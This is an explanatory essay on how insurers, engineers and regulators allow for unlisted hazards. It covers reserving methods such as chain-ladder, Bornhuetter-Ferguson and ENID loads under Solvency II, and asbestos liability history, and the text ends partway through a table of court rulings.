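# How insurers, engineers, banks and governments provide for unknown hazards, and what carries over to advanced AI

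## What counts as an unknown hazard, and what it means to provide for one

An unknown hazard is a cause of loss that nobody has listed when someone decides how much to set aside against losses. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, the first full-scale calculation of accident risk at American nuclear power plants, put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett trace the accident mainly to poor diagnostic equipment in the control room, a factor missing from the study's estimate of the chance of losing emergency cooling.

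Several trades have long had to provide for unlisted hazards. Insurers hold money for claims that have not arrived, and structural engineers make beams stronger than the expected load requires. Bank supervisors make banks add to the risk estimates from their own models. Civil-emergency planners prepare responders for disasters that no plan describes. Each of these is an allowance, meaning anything held against unlisted hazards, whether money, strength, time, capital or spare capability. People who build or regulate advanced AI face the same task, but they have no record of catastrophes to help them decide how large an allowance should be.

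### Four kinds of ignorance

When people call a loss unforeseen they may mean any of four things, and the remedies differ.

The mildest kind of unknown is ordinary variation in a known risk. A motor insurer that expects 1,000 claims a year will see 1,030 in some years and 970 in others, even if its estimate is right. The *NASA Risk Management Handbook* (Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues, 2024), the US space agency's guidance for its own programmes, calls this element of chance aleatory uncertainty. It distinguishes this from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from imperfect knowledge of the activity itself. More data will not reduce the yearly variation, so the insurer sells many policies and keeps some money in reserve.

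The insurer's figure of 1,000 may also be wrong. The hazard is then underappreciated, meaning that the risk is known but its estimated probability is mistaken. Engineers knew that the space shuttle Challenger's O-ring seals could fail in the cold and that insulating foam could damage Columbia, but they underestimated both risks before the shuttles were lost. A single loss rarely shows whether the estimate was wrong or the loss was just bad luck. Benjamin and colleagues count the Fukushima reactor accident as a known risk because there has been only one accident of its type, so nobody can rule out that it was a random and extremely rare event.

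A known cause can also act by an unforeseen route. The Reactor Safety Study listed loss of cooling water, but its estimate did not include the possibility that operators could not tell from their instruments what the reactor was doing. The sociologist Charles Perrow traced many such accidents to hidden interactions, in which a fault in one subsystem spreads to another because the two share pipes or valves or sit close together. Tests of single subsystems tend to miss these routes. Testing the whole system in real conditions might find them, but it usually costs too much to repeat often enough. Emergency planning has the same weakness. British planners, for example, had prepared for pandemic influenza when Covid-19 arrived.

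The last case is a cause that nobody listed, which is an unknown hazard in the strict sense. The costly example from insurance is asbestos disease, for which the insurers who later paid had set aside no reserves. In engineering, Benjamin and colleagues liken unknown hazards to "errors of commission", in which an operator does something wrong or something that no procedure called for. Such errors set off the Chernobyl accident, and the risk analyses of the time did not cover them.

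The borders between the four depend on how finely an analyst divides the list of hazards. An analyst who lists "loss of cooling, from any cause" has included the accident at Three Mile Island, though perhaps with too low an estimate of the risk. Coarse categories turn unknown hazards into underappreciated ones. This is a good reason to estimate the two together, as Benjamin and colleagues do.

A hazard can also be missing from an official list but known to experts. In April 2010 ash from an Icelandic volcano shut down air travel across much of Europe and cost the British economy hundreds of millions of pounds. According to Research Professional News' *Concerns over lack of transparency in UK science advice during emergencies*, the government had removed the disruption of air travel by natural disasters from its national risk assessment in 2009, although earth scientists objected. A parliamentary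 committee later found no explanation for the decision, as Public Finance's *Scientific advice 'absent from emergency planning'* reported. In effect, the government had set a known probability to zero. Better consultation could have corrected that, but it could not have identified a cause that nobody had thought of.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes this distinction in its guidance on risk calculations. Analysts sometimes choose to leave out contributors to a plant's risk, such as earthquakes or accidents during shutdown. The NRC accepts a deliberately pessimistic calculation to show that such a gap is small. It says this approach works only for known gaps, and it leaves unknown contributors to other methods, such as safety margins.

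### Why a list gives a lower bound

Most calculations of accident risk start from a list of scenarios. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines a risk as a set of triplets, each with a scenario, its probability and its damage. A probabilistic risk assessment builds such a list for a plant or a spacecraft and sums the probabilities.

Take one kind of loss, say a core melt within a year. Either at least one listed scenario brings it about, or only unlisted ones do. These two cases cannot overlap and together they cover everything, so

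P(total) = P(listed) + P(unlisted only)

No probability is negative, so the total cannot be smaller than P(listed). An analyst who reports P(listed) as the whole risk has assumed that the second term is zero, usually without meaning to. Suppose three independent listed scenarios have probabilities of 1%, 2% and 3%. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97), or about 5.9%. If an unlisted cause, also independent, has a 2% chance, the true total is about 7.8%, nearly a third more than the reported figure. Dezfuli and colleagues call a risk figure based only on identified scenarios "systematically non-conservative".

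The bound holds only if the listed estimates are right. Simple addition in the example gives 6%, slightly more than 5.9%, because it counts years in which both scenarios happen twice. Kaplan and Garrick avoid this by requiring mutually exclusive categories, and the difference is trivial for rare events. Pessimistic estimates matter more, because if analysts have padded every listed probability, the sum may exceed the true total even when whole causes are missing. This padding is not an allowance for the missing causes, since its size reflects doubts about the listed scenarios and need not depend on what was left out.

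Critics of the Reactor Safety Study objected that any list of scenarios is finite and leaves out the ones nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick answered that a risk analysis of any alternative to a reactor would also be incomplete, so incompleteness alone cannot decide between them. That is fair, but the risk from the missing scenarios cancels out of a comparison only if it is about equal on both sides. Dezfuli and colleagues give reasons to expect that it isn't, since novelty, complexity and schedule pressure all tend to increase it. A new design and an old one with the same calculated risk therefore do not have the same total risk.

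As a remedy, Kaplan and Garrick also proposed adding a line called "other" to the list and giving it a probability like any other line. The evidence for that probability is that no "other" scenario has happened yet, and Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much weight to give that record. If unlisted scenarios occurred once per 100 plant-years on average, there would be about a 90% chance of seeing none in 10 plant-years, so a record that short would be only weak evidence against that rate. Seeing none in 500 plant-years would have less than a 1% chance, and would suggest that the assumed rate was much too high.

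This evidence is limited because, as Kaplan and Garrick note, a scenario that occurs moves from "other" to the named part of the list. The count for "other" therefore stays at zero however often surprises happen. After Three Mile Island, for example, an analyst could add a line for control-room instruments and again report zero under "other". A more informative count is the number of past losses whose causes were not on the list when they occurred.

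*The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, a conference address (Garrick, 2018), still ranked incompleteness above every other criticism of quantitative risk analysis. Garrick blamed much of it on analysts choosing to skip fuller assessments, which they know how to do, because regulations do not require them. His complaint concerns known omissions, such as recovery after an accident or failures of surrounding infrastructure. Fuller assessments would reduce the amount of risk left out, but nobody could say when none was missing.

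### Five forms of allowance

Allowances take five basic forms, and most trades combine two or three of them.

| Form | How it works | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Add money | A fund pays for losses or overruns that the plan did not include | Insurers, banks, managers of large projects |
| Add strength | A structure can bear more than the largest load that its designers expect | Structural and mechanical engineers |
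| Add a multiplier to a probability | Analysts raise a calculated risk before they compare it with a limit | Some spacecraft safety analysts; banks do something similar to their models' estimates |
| Limit exposure | A contract or a rule caps how much anyone can lose | Insurers, through exclusions and caps on payment |
| Build a response that works whatever the cause | People and equipment can contain harm from many sources | Civil-emergency planners, nuclear operators |

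Money is the most flexible of these, because funds set aside for fire damage can also pay for flood damage. But money only compensates for losses after they happen, and it is of little use when it cannot repair the loss. Strength prevents failure only if the unknown hazard affects the property that the engineer strengthened. A bridge that can carry three times its expected traffic has a safety factor of 3 against weight, but it may have no margin against corrosion.

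Applying the multiplier can change whether a design is accepted. Suppose an agency will accept at most a 1 in 100 chance of losing a crew, and its analysts calculate 1 in 150 from listed scenarios, so the design passes. If the analysts then assume that unknown and underappreciated hazards add as much risk as the listed scenarios (a margin ratio of 1), the total becomes 1 in 75 and the same design fails. The agency must then improve the design, openly accept a higher risk or stop. Benjamin and colleagues point out that space, reactor and nuclear-weapons programmes routinely require margins on cost, schedule and mass, but have traditionally required none on accident probabilities. They argue that leaving out this margin amounts to assuming that the unknown risk is small.

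A limit on exposure has the advantage of not requiring a probability estimate. An insurer that caps its payment at £5 million per customer knows the most it can lose on each one, whatever the cause. The customer bears any loss above the cap, except for any part the government has promised to pay, an arrangement called a backstop.

General responses are possible because many safeguards protect against more than the kind of accident that prompted them. After the Columbia accident, NASA began to photograph the shuttle's surface in orbit to look for foam damage that astronauts might repair. The same inspection could catch damage from a different hazard, micrometeoroids and orbital debris. A fix for the foam alone, such as a new formula, would not have helped detect that damage.

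### Reserve and capital, expected loss and tail loss

An insurer divides its financial allowance into a reserve and capital. The reserve is for claims the insurer expects to pay on policies already sold, so it is based on the expected loss, which is the average loss across all outcomes, weighted by probability. Capital is the money above the reserve that keeps the insurer solvent when losses are worse than expected, so it has to be based on the tail, the rare and very bad outcomes.

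Suppose an insurer covers 100 factories for a year, and each has an independent 1% chance of a fire that costs £10 million. On average there is one fire, so the expected loss and the reserve are £10 million. The insurer also wants enough money to pay all claims in 199 years out of 200. There are four fires or fewer in about 99.7% of years, so £40 million is enough, and the insurer holds £30 million of capital on top of the reserve.

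The list might have missed a defect in a part that 20 of the factories share, with a 1% chance of costing £200 million in the year. Including it raises the expected loss by only £2 million, to £12 million, but raises the money needed to cover losses in 199 years out of 200 from £40 million to £210 million. The capital within that sum rises from £30 million to £198 million. Leaving out the defect would therefore make the reserve about a sixth too small, which a firm could probably survive, and the capital too small by a factor of more than six.

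Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance whenever the products match. A 1% chance of losing £200 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of £2 million, but a £200 million loss could bankrupt an insurer that can absorb £2 million. An allowance based on average losses can look adequate for decades and still be far too small when a rare disaster happens.

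### What to ask of any allowance

The first thing to find out about an allowance for unknown hazards is how its size was set. It may be based on past surprises in similar work, a convention, expert judgment or whatever money remained in the budget. A record of past surprises is the best basis, but someone has to choose which past work counts as similar, and that choice can change the allowance a good deal.

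It also matters who bears the loss if the allowance is too small. If the shared defect hits the insurer that holds £40 million, its shareholders lose their capital and its customers are still £160 million short, unless the state covers the gap. With a spacecraft or a reactor, the crew or the neighbours are harmed, and they seldom set the margin. People who set an allowance but don't bear the shortfall have a reason to set it low.

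It is hardest to establish what evidence would show that the allowance was wrong. Auditors can check a cost allowance while a project is under way. They could see the estimated cost of the James Webb Space Telescope rise from $1.6 billion in 1996 to $8.8 billion in 2013, for example. Observers get no such warning that an accident probability is wrong. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 100 per flight with 95% confidence would take about 300 flights in a row without a loss, and the space shuttle flew 135 times in all.

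## Reserving for unreported claims and for events absent from the data

When an insurer closes its annual accounts, it owes money for accidents that nobody has told it about. A driver injured in December may not claim until spring, and a worker who breathed in harmful dust may not fall ill for thirty years. Insurers call these claims incurred but not reported, or IBNR, and actuaries estimate them from how quickly earlier claims came in. *Solvency II Technical Provisions for General Insurers* (Dreksler, Allen and colleagues, 2015) lists the chain-ladder and Bornhuetter-Ferguson methods among the usual techniques. Both can work well when future claims resemble past ones, but they don't provide for a cause of loss that nobody has met before, so European and British insurers have to consider a separate addition for it.

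### The chain-ladder method

The table shows the claims, in millions of pounds, that customers have reported so far to a hypothetical insurer with three years of policies. Each figure includes the claims counted to its left.

| Policies sold in | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 150 | 165 |
| Year 2 | 110 | 165 | |
| Year 3 | 120 | | |

The actuary first measures how much claims grow from one column to the next. Years 1 and 2 together had 210 of claims after one year and 315 after two, so the growth, called a development factor, is 315 ÷ 210 = 1.5. Only year 1 has reached the last column, so the last factor is calculated from that year alone and is 165 ÷ 150 = 1.1.

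The actuary then applies these factors to the unfinished rows. Year 2 should end at 165 × 1.1 = 181.5, which is 16.5 more than customers have reported. Year 3 should end at 120 × 1.5 × 1.1 = 198, which is 78 more. If year 1 has no further claims to come, the insurer needs to reserve £94.5 million. This sum covers both unreported claims and reported claims that turn out to cost more than expected, since the method does not separate them.

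The estimate assumes that year 3 claims will develop as those from years 1 and 2 did. This is usually reasonable for household or motor damage claims, which people report quickly and in large numbers.

### Why a new cause projects to zero

Suppose a material in some of the insured buildings is slowly making people ill, but nobody has claimed yet. Reported claims from this cause are zero, so multiplying them by 1.5 and 1.1, or by any larger factors, still gives zero. The £94.5 million estimate covers only causes that have already produced claims, so it includes nothing for this illness.

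Actuaries often use the Bornhuetter-Ferguson method when a policy year has too few claims to project from. It starts from a prior loss ratio, the share of premiums that the insurer expected to pay out in claims. Say the insurer collected £250 million in premiums in year 3 and expected to pay out 80% of it, or £200 million. The development factors imply that customers report 60.6% of all claims (1/1.65) in the first year. The other 39.4% are still to come, so the estimate for unreported claims is 39.4% of £200 million, or £78.8 million. This estimate would be the same even if nobody had claimed yet, whereas the chain-ladder estimate would be zero.

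This helps with the illness only if the 80% allowed for it. Insurers can take an expected loss ratio from their pricing work or business plan. Dreksler and colleagues, discussing the use of these ratios for unexpired cover, caution that a plan may be out of date if recent claims have differed from what the planners expected. A cause that no underwriter had thought of will be missing from both the pricing work and the plan.

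If the illness eventually costs 10% of premiums, or £25 million, the right estimate for year 3 is £103.8 million. Raising the loss ratio to 90% would increase the estimate only to £88.6 million, because the actuary would still be assuming that customers had reported 60.6% of the new claims, when they had reported none. The insurer needs a new loss ratio and a new reporting pattern, and it has no data for either.

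The new cause also disrupts the estimates once claims start to arrive. A traffic accident produces claims on one year's policies, but an illness that follows long exposure, or a court ruling that widens liability, can produce claims on many years' policies at once. Suppose that in year 4 a ruling adds £20 million of claims to each of years 1, 2 and 3, and that policies sold in year 4 start with £130 million of ordinary claims. The total for year 1, which the actuary had assumed would not grow further, rises from £165 million to £185 million. The two development factors rise to 1.56 and 1.16, and the growth in year 1 adds a third, of 1.12.

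With these factors, the estimate of unreported claims is £220 million, compared with £102.5 million without the ruling. The £60 million of new claims has raised the estimate by £117.5 million because the method projects the jump onto every later policy year. The triangle can't show whether the ruling produced a single batch of claims or the first of several decades of claims, as with asbestos. In the first case the estimate is more than twice what the insurer needs, and in the second it may be far too low.

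Inflation also affects open claims from every policy year at once. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Solvency II* (2014) sets out what the British supervisor expects of general insurers' reserves and capital models. It lets firms use capital modelling methods that ignore such calendar-year effects only if they have shown that the results still reflect the extra volatility, or if another part of the model captures it. It also objects to models that recalculate reserves automatically with a basic chain ladder, where these would miss the judgement an actuary would apply after a legal ruling. The supervisor asked for judgement again when inflation rose in 2022. Its letter on claims inflation, *Insights from thematic review*, encouraged firms to consider the uncertainty until they had data to support their judgements.

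### What the rules require

Solvency II, the European Union's rulebook for insurers, took effect in January 2016, and Britain adopted it too. It requires a reserve equal to the probability-weighted average of all future cash flows. In their accounts, insurers had generally averaged only reasonably foreseeable outcomes. Under Solvency II, they must also give some weight to outcomes that they, and perhaps the whole industry, have never experienced.

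The directive does not mention an addition for missing events. In advice published in October 2009, European supervisors concluded that one was needed, because any model fitted to past claims produces an average of developments similar to past ones, and somebody must use judgement to add what the history lacks. The specifications for a 2010 trial of the rules stated this less firmly, and suggested that the chain-ladder method can sometimes allow for all possible scenarios implicitly. The method cannot do this for a cause that has never produced a claim, but it plausibly can for surprises that recur. If courts widened liability every few years, for example, the claims history would contain several such rulings and the development factors would reflect them.

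Actuaries first called the missing outcomes "binary events" or "extreme events". The European actuaries' association used "binary events" in an early report and gave as examples a new type of latent claim, a law that changes past claims and a period of high inflation. The Prudential Regulation Authority prefers "events not in data", or ENID, because "binary" and "extreme" suggest something rare or very large, and an event can be missing from the data without being either.

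An actuary can create such a gap by removing a real event from the data. Suppose £15 million of year 2's claims in the triangle came from one unusual fire, and the actuary removes those claims because they distort the pattern. The first development factor falls from 1.5 to 1.43, and the estimate of unreported claims for year 3 falls from £78 million to £68.6 million. The supervisor expects firms that remove outliers to make an allowance for them, unless the firms have shown that nothing similar could happen again.

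ENID is therefore a wider category than unknown hazards. It includes a tsunami in Florida, which anyone can imagine but no insurer's claims history contains, and underappreciated hazards whose few past claims give too low an estimate. Dreksler and colleagues point out that a favourable court decision or a better way of handling claims may also be missing from the history, so the adjustment could in principle reduce the reserve. They define the ENID load as the amount needed to bring the existing estimate to an average over all possible outcomes.

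Their definition makes the load depend on what an insurer has already included. They describe two imaginary firms facing the same court case and introducing the same new claims process, which should cut settlements by 5%. "Blinkered Actuary Re" projects from past data alone, so its load has to account for both. "Super Actuary Re" has already included the court case in its estimate, so it needs a different load. Comparing the two loads as percentages would reveal little about which firm was better prepared.

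The adjustment has to cover claims from accidents that have already happened and claims from future accidents under policies the insurer has already agreed to. Those future accidents fall within a short period. An insurer that sells only annual policies, at most a month before they start, has to consider only the next 13 months. A meteor strike matters only to claims from future accidents, but a newly discovered disease can affect both kinds, since some of the harm may have happened under old policies.

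### Setting the load from history, scenarios or a percentage

Lloyd's of London, a market in which separate syndicates of investors underwrite insurance, issued guidance in 2010 on reserves under the new rules and updated it in March 2011. At the time, most actuaries allowed for events absent from the data by choosing somewhat more cautious assumptions throughout their calculations. Lloyd's advised against continuing this in most cases, because nobody could see how much had been added or why. It wanted an explicit amount and suggested several ways to arrive at one.

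An insurer can count the surprises of the past 30 or 40 years. Lloyd's mainly had in mind health hazards such as asbestos, pollution, tainted blood products and silicone implants. If three of them emerged in 30 years and each added 20% to reserves on average, the expected cost is 0.1 × 20%, or 2% of reserves for each year in which a new one could emerge. This method usefully measures how often the industry was surprised, including by causes nobody had listed. But three events are a very small sample, and the next one may be unlike any of them. The method also makes no allowance for large accidents during the unexpired part of existing policies.

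In the scenario method, underwriters, claims managers, actuaries and reinsurance managers meet to imagine events that could change future payments, and they give each one a probability and a cost. Lloyd's offered a starting list that included nanotechnology, electromagnetic fields, genetically modified crops, court rulings that override policy conditions, and very large volcanic eruptions.

For the insurer with £94.5 million of unreported claims, such a meeting might produce the following:

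| Scenario | Probability | Change in cost | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court ruling raises awards | 10% | +£10 million | +£1 million |
| New disease | 1% | +£200 million | +£2 million |
| Better claims handling | 20% | −£5 million | −£1 million |
| Total | | | +£2 million |

The load is £2 million, or 2.1% of the reserve. If the group had given the disease a 2% chance, the load would have doubled to £4 million, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell 1% from 2% for something that has never happened. Lloyd's thought it "almost impossible" to assign realistic probabilities and costs to such losses. The method also covers only events that somebody at the meeting has thought of, so it helps more with underappreciated hazards than with unknown ones.

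Dreksler and colleagues recommend holding the meeting even if an insurer calculates its load some other way. The insurer can check its other method against the result, and people from different departments may challenge each other's ideas of what is likely. The minutes also give a supervisor evidence of how the insurer reached its figure.

Some insurers add a percentage, chosen from benchmarks and expert judgement. This is quick, but the Prudential Regulation Authority does not accept a simple percentage without justification, which is hard to find. Dreksler and colleagues knew of no reliable benchmarks. Lloyd's had published some indicative figures but said insurers should not use them as benchmarks.

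### The truncated-distribution method

In 2011, Lloyd's encouraged an approach that treats the claims history as a sample missing its worst outcomes. The actuary chooses a probability distribution for the full range of possible costs, decides how much of its upper end is missing from the data, and calculates how much this omission lowers the average.

The usual choice is a lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve. Costs can never be negative on this curve, and very high costs are more likely than on a bell curve. Its spread depends on one number, σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm. If the chosen cut-off, q, is 0.99, the data include only the 99% of outcomes with the lowest costs.

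Krvavych (2015), in *Binary Events Loading for Solvency II Technical Provisions*, derives the load from the average of the curve below the cut-off. If M is the average over all outcomes, the average over those that the data can show is

M × Φ(z_q − σ) / q

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x, and z_q is the value it falls below with probability q, which is 2.326 for q = 0.99. The term Φ(z_q − σ) is the share of the total expected cost that comes from outcomes below the cut-off. Those outcomes make up a fraction q of all cases, so dividing by q gives the average over them alone.

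The required load is the full average divided by the visible one, minus 1:

Load = q / Φ(z_q − σ) − 1

With q = 0.99 and σ = 0.3, Φ(2.026) is 0.979 and the load is about 1.2%. With σ = 0.8, Φ(1.526) is 0.937 and the load is about 5.7%. These loads add £1.1 million and £5.4 million to the reserve of £94.5 million. The load is larger for the more variable business because the rarest 1% of outcomes account for 6.3% of its expected cost, compared with 2.1% for the less variable business.

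An actuary has to estimate σ from data that lack the worst outcomes, which makes the business look steadier than it is. Krvavych corrects for this, and the table below gives his exact loads for a lognormal curve. The left-hand column shows the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) calculated from the incomplete data.

| Variation seen in the data | Worst 1 in 20 missing | Worst 1 in 50 missing | Worst 1 in 100 missing |
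|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 3.1% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 5.2% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 11.1% | 4.8% | 2.6% |

The correction matters most for volatile business. If the observed variation is 50% and the worst 1 in 20 outcomes are missing from the data, an actuary who put that 50% straight into the formula would get 8.0% instead of 11.1%.

Lloyd's *Solvency II Internal Model SCR & TP workshop* (April 2011) illustrated the method with real figures. Lloyd's fitted a lognormal curve with σ = 0.89 to individual syndicates' loss ratios for workers' compensation policies from 1993 to 2009. The average of the fitted curve was 117.8% of premiums. With the worst 1 in 200 outcomes cut off, Lloyd's put the average at 112.4%. Dividing the first average by the second gave a load of 4.83%.

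That figure is slightly too high. It matches the formula without the factor q, which treats the remaining 99.5% of cases as if they were all cases. With q included, the visible average is about 113.0% and the load about 4.3%. The error is small here, but Kirk and Krvavych (2016), in *‘ENID Loading’*, calculated that leaving out q can overstate the load by 65% to 350% for business with variation of 10% to 35%, where the data show events up to about 1 in 20. They also found both versions of the formula in use.

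Lloyd's then had to spread the load across policy years. The 4.83% applied to all the claims a year would ever produce, and for older years most of those had already been reported. Adding the full load would have raised the small reserve left for 1993 by 90%. Lloyd's therefore reduced the load by 15% for each year of age, which brought the increase for 1993 down to 5.7%. This is sensible if surprises become less likely as a policy year ages, but it suits latent disease poorly, because those claims can arrive decades after the insurer sold the cover.

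### What the formula assumes

The calculation is valid only if the missing tail follows the same curve as the observed data. With σ = 0.3 and a 1 in 100 cut-off, the missing outcomes cost on average 2.1 times the overall mean, but that figure comes from extending the curve for ordinary claims.

A new disease need not behave like an unusually bad year for existing causes. If it had the same 1% chance but raised total claims to ten times the visible average, the right load would be 9%. The formula would still give 1.2%, because the data beforehand would look the same.

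Kirk and Krvavych accept that the usual formula does not allow for having chosen the wrong curve. Their alternative method does not assume a lognormal, and it accounts for how lopsided the distribution of costs is. With the worst 1 in 20 outcomes missing and variation of 10% to 35%, their loads range from 1.3% to 7.8%, compared with 1.35% to 5.9% for the lognormal. This is an improvement for business with known but irregular tails. The actuary still has to choose the degree of lopsidedness, and the claims history does not show how a new cause would change it.

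The choice of cut-off matters at least as much. Lloyd's suggested that firms could take 1 in 200 as the limit of what is realistically foreseeable, to match the capital standard. Kirk and Krvavych found that, for a lognormal distribution with variation between 10% and 35%, an insurer whose estimates covered everything up to a 1 in 200 outcome would need a load of less than 0.75%. An insurer with a typical variation of 15% would have to say that its estimates covered outcomes only up to 1 in 12 to justify a load of 3%, or up to 1 in 8 to justify a load of 5%.

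Lloyd's reached a load of nearly 5% with a cut-off of 1 in 200 because its workers' compensation data were much more variable. The loss ratios of individual syndicates in single years had a standard deviation larger than their mean. A large insurer's total reserve varies far less because it combines many policies and years. An actuary can therefore get quite different loads for the same business, depending on whether the curve is fitted to single-year loss ratios or to the total reserve, before making any judgement about unknown events.

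### What insurers have held in practice

The most direct evidence on the size of loads is old. In *Solvency II TPs*, slides for a discussion among Irish actuaries, Dreksler and Kirk (2012) cite a range of 2% to 5% from Lloyd's guidance. They add that some insurers used zero, arguing that their existing methods already allowed for the full range of outcomes. They saw no consensus on method, and neither did Dreksler and colleagues in their later paper. By then Lloyd's was using the truncated distribution for the market's combined reserves, but the firms that manage its syndicates could choose another method.

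Kirk later recalled that when the guidance was being developed in 2009, he thought actuaries had to do something, that the method should be simple and easy to explain, and "Surely it can't be a big number". Market data gave indicative loads of 3% to 5%, and Lloyd's expected better methods to follow. Kirk and Krvavych concluded in 2016 that the original estimates had been sensible. But their own calculations suggest that loads of that size are hard to reconcile with the 1 in 200 foresight that many insurers claimed for ordinary business.

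No public survey appears to show what loads insurers hold now, but Barnett Waddingham's *Capital benchmarking survey 2026* (2026) found that the coefficient of variation of reserves, which the formula uses, was between 10% and 50% for most classes of business. Over that range, Krvavych's table gives loads of 0.3% to 2.6% if the worst 1 in 100 outcomes are missing, and 1.4% to 11.1% if the worst 1 in 20 are missing. An insurer that reports a load without this cut-off omits the assumption that most affects the load.

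### Objections to the load

Many actuaries doubted from the start that anyone could validate a load for events absent from the data. An insurer can compare its ordinary reserves with the claims that later arrive and correct its method within a few years, although Dreksler and Kirk note that even this means comparing a whole predicted distribution with one observed result. If a load covers events that may happen once a century, an insurer would expect ten years without one whether the load was right, twice what it should be or half.

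Supporters reply that a supervisor can at least check the reasoning. Kirk and Krvavych suggest taking the load from the same curve that the insurer uses in its capital model, so that the two have to agree. A supervisor can then ask why a firm claims 1 in 200 foresight in one calculation but holds a load that implies 1 in 12 in another. This check is useful for exposing an inconsistent load, but it cannot show that a consistent load is large enough.

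Another worry is that managers could use the load to smooth reported profits, adding to it in good years and releasing it in bad ones. Solvency II requires insurers to remove margins for caution from their best estimates, and a vague allowance for unknown events would be an easy way to put them back. The sums are large enough to be tempting, since Lloyd's reported net reserves of £28.0 billion for its market in the 2010 trial of the rules, which made each percentage point of load worth roughly £280 million.

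The main safeguard is documentation. Lloyd's wanted an explicit load for each line of business, with a written record of the method. Dreksler and colleagues would let an insurer carry over the part of an existing management adjustment that relates to specific events, and would remove the rest as margin. That test works well for a known court case but is less help with unknown hazards, because a manager who cannot name the event may be making an honest allowance or adding extra margin. Bank supervisors face a similar difficulty with margins of conservatism, the additions they require for faults in banks' risk models. Writing down the cut-off and keeping it fixed from year to year would at least make a convenient change visible.

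Dreksler and Kirk also asked whether insurers should cover the whole problem with capital, as most did before Solvency II, instead of adding a small percentage to reserves. In the scenario table above, the insurer adds £2 million to its reserve for a disease that would cost £200 million. That addition would cover only 1% of the cost if the disease arrived, and would be unnecessary otherwise.

The load will not keep an insurer solvent, as the objection says. But an average that leaves out the worst outcomes is too low, and an insurer that prices by it will undercharge every year. Leaving missing events to capital alone would also be risky. Capital models start from the reserves and project how they might change over a year, so a cause that is missing from the reserves can easily be missing from the capital too.

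The Prudential Regulation Authority expects insurers to consider events not in their data when setting both reserves and capital. Its example is a liability catastrophe, in which many policies that had seemed independent produce claims together. A few recent years of data may contain no such event. An insurer that fitted its capital model only to those years would treat its policies as more independent than they are, and would hold too little capital even if it had added the right amount to its reserves.

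## Asbestos: a cause of loss missing from the reserves

Asbestos is the standard example of a liability catastrophe. Manufacturers put this fibrous mineral into pipe covering, roofing and fireproof cloth because it does not burn. Its dust can cause asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. By the end of 2024 American insurers had paid or reserved about $97 billion for asbestos claims, mostly under policies from decades when underwriters charged nothing for the risk.

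### Cover without an end date

In those decades businesses usually bought liability insurance on an occurrence basis. Such a policy pays for injury that happens during the policy year, however late the claim arrives. An insurer that covered an insulation maker in 1955 could therefore owe money in 1985 for dust that a worker breathed in 1955. Underwriters based premiums on the claims they were seeing, and asbestos disease had produced hardly any against manufacturers.

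Some life insurers had acted much earlier. A bulletin of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1918) on lung disease in dusty trades reported that American and Canadian life insurers generally declined asbestos workers because of the "assumed health-injurious conditions" of the industry. Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the life insurer Prudential, wrote the bulletin using his company's death records. Accounts of asbestos often cite it as proof of this, but mislabel it a "Prudential report".

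The word "assumed" was accurate, because Hoffman had little evidence. Prudential had recorded only 13 deaths of asbestos workers from 1907 to 1914, three of them from tuberculosis, and he called the figures insufficient for definite conclusions. He also had a British factory inspector's report of five deaths in five years among fewer than 40 workers at one weaving plant, and a single post-mortem. Life insurers acted on suspicion because turning away an applicant cost them only one premium.

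Life insurers also had better information than liability insurers. Dublin (1917) explained in *Causes of Death, by Occupation* that the large companies selling life cover to working people paid many death claims a year and recorded each person's job and cause of death. A liability insurer learned of an illness only when somebody sued its customer. Life underwriters were still discussing the health of asbestos workers in April 1957, when the Home Office Life Underwriters Association (1957) heard a paper on it. Liability insurers went on selling occurrence cover to asbestos manufacturers.

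### From medical evidence to legal liability

In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the ruling that opened manufacturers to claims from insulation workers, the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court set out what doctors had known about asbestos. A British doctor described asbestosis in a textile worker in 1924. American doctors reported cases in insulation workers as early as 1934, and by the mid-1930s the hazard was common knowledge among specialists.

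In 1945 researchers conducted a large survey of insulation workers in US Navy shipyards, found only three cases of asbestosis and concluded that the work was relatively safe. The result was misleading because 95% of the men had done the work for less than ten years, and asbestosis usually takes ten to twenty years to become diagnosable. An actuary would make the same mistake by treating a policy year as complete after its first few months. In 1965 Irving Selikoff and colleagues published a study of 1,522 insulation workers that found signs of asbestosis in almost half of them, and in over 90% of those with more than forty years in the trade.

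Clarence Borel installed insulation from 1936 to 1969. He sued eleven manufacturers, and a jury put his damages at $79,436. Four firms had settled for a total of about a quarter of that. The appeals court held six others jointly liable for the rest, so each could have to pay the share of any that became insolvent.

The sum was small, but the reasoning applied to thousands of other workers. The judges held each manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert, which meant it had to follow the research and test its product. They also accepted that nobody could tell which exposure had caused the disease, because dust from every year of work contributes to it. A worker could therefore sue many firms for products sold over decades.

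### Which year's policy pays

Nobody can tell which occurrence policy covers an injury without knowing when the injury happened. American appeal courts gave three different answers for asbestos within about two years. For example, a worker might have breathed asbestos dust from 1950 to 1969, fallen ill in 1975 and won $1 million from a manufacturer that one insurer had covered from 1960 to 1964.

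| Ruling | Policy years that must pay | What this insurer owes |
|---|---|---|
| *Forty-Eight Insulations* (1980) | Years of exposure, 1950 to 1969, in equal shares | $250,000 |
| *Keene* (1981) | Every year from first exposure to illness; the manufacturer picks a policy | Up to $1 million, before it recovers anything from other insurers |
| *Eagle-Picher* (1982) | The year when a doctor could diagnose the disease, 1975 | Nothing |

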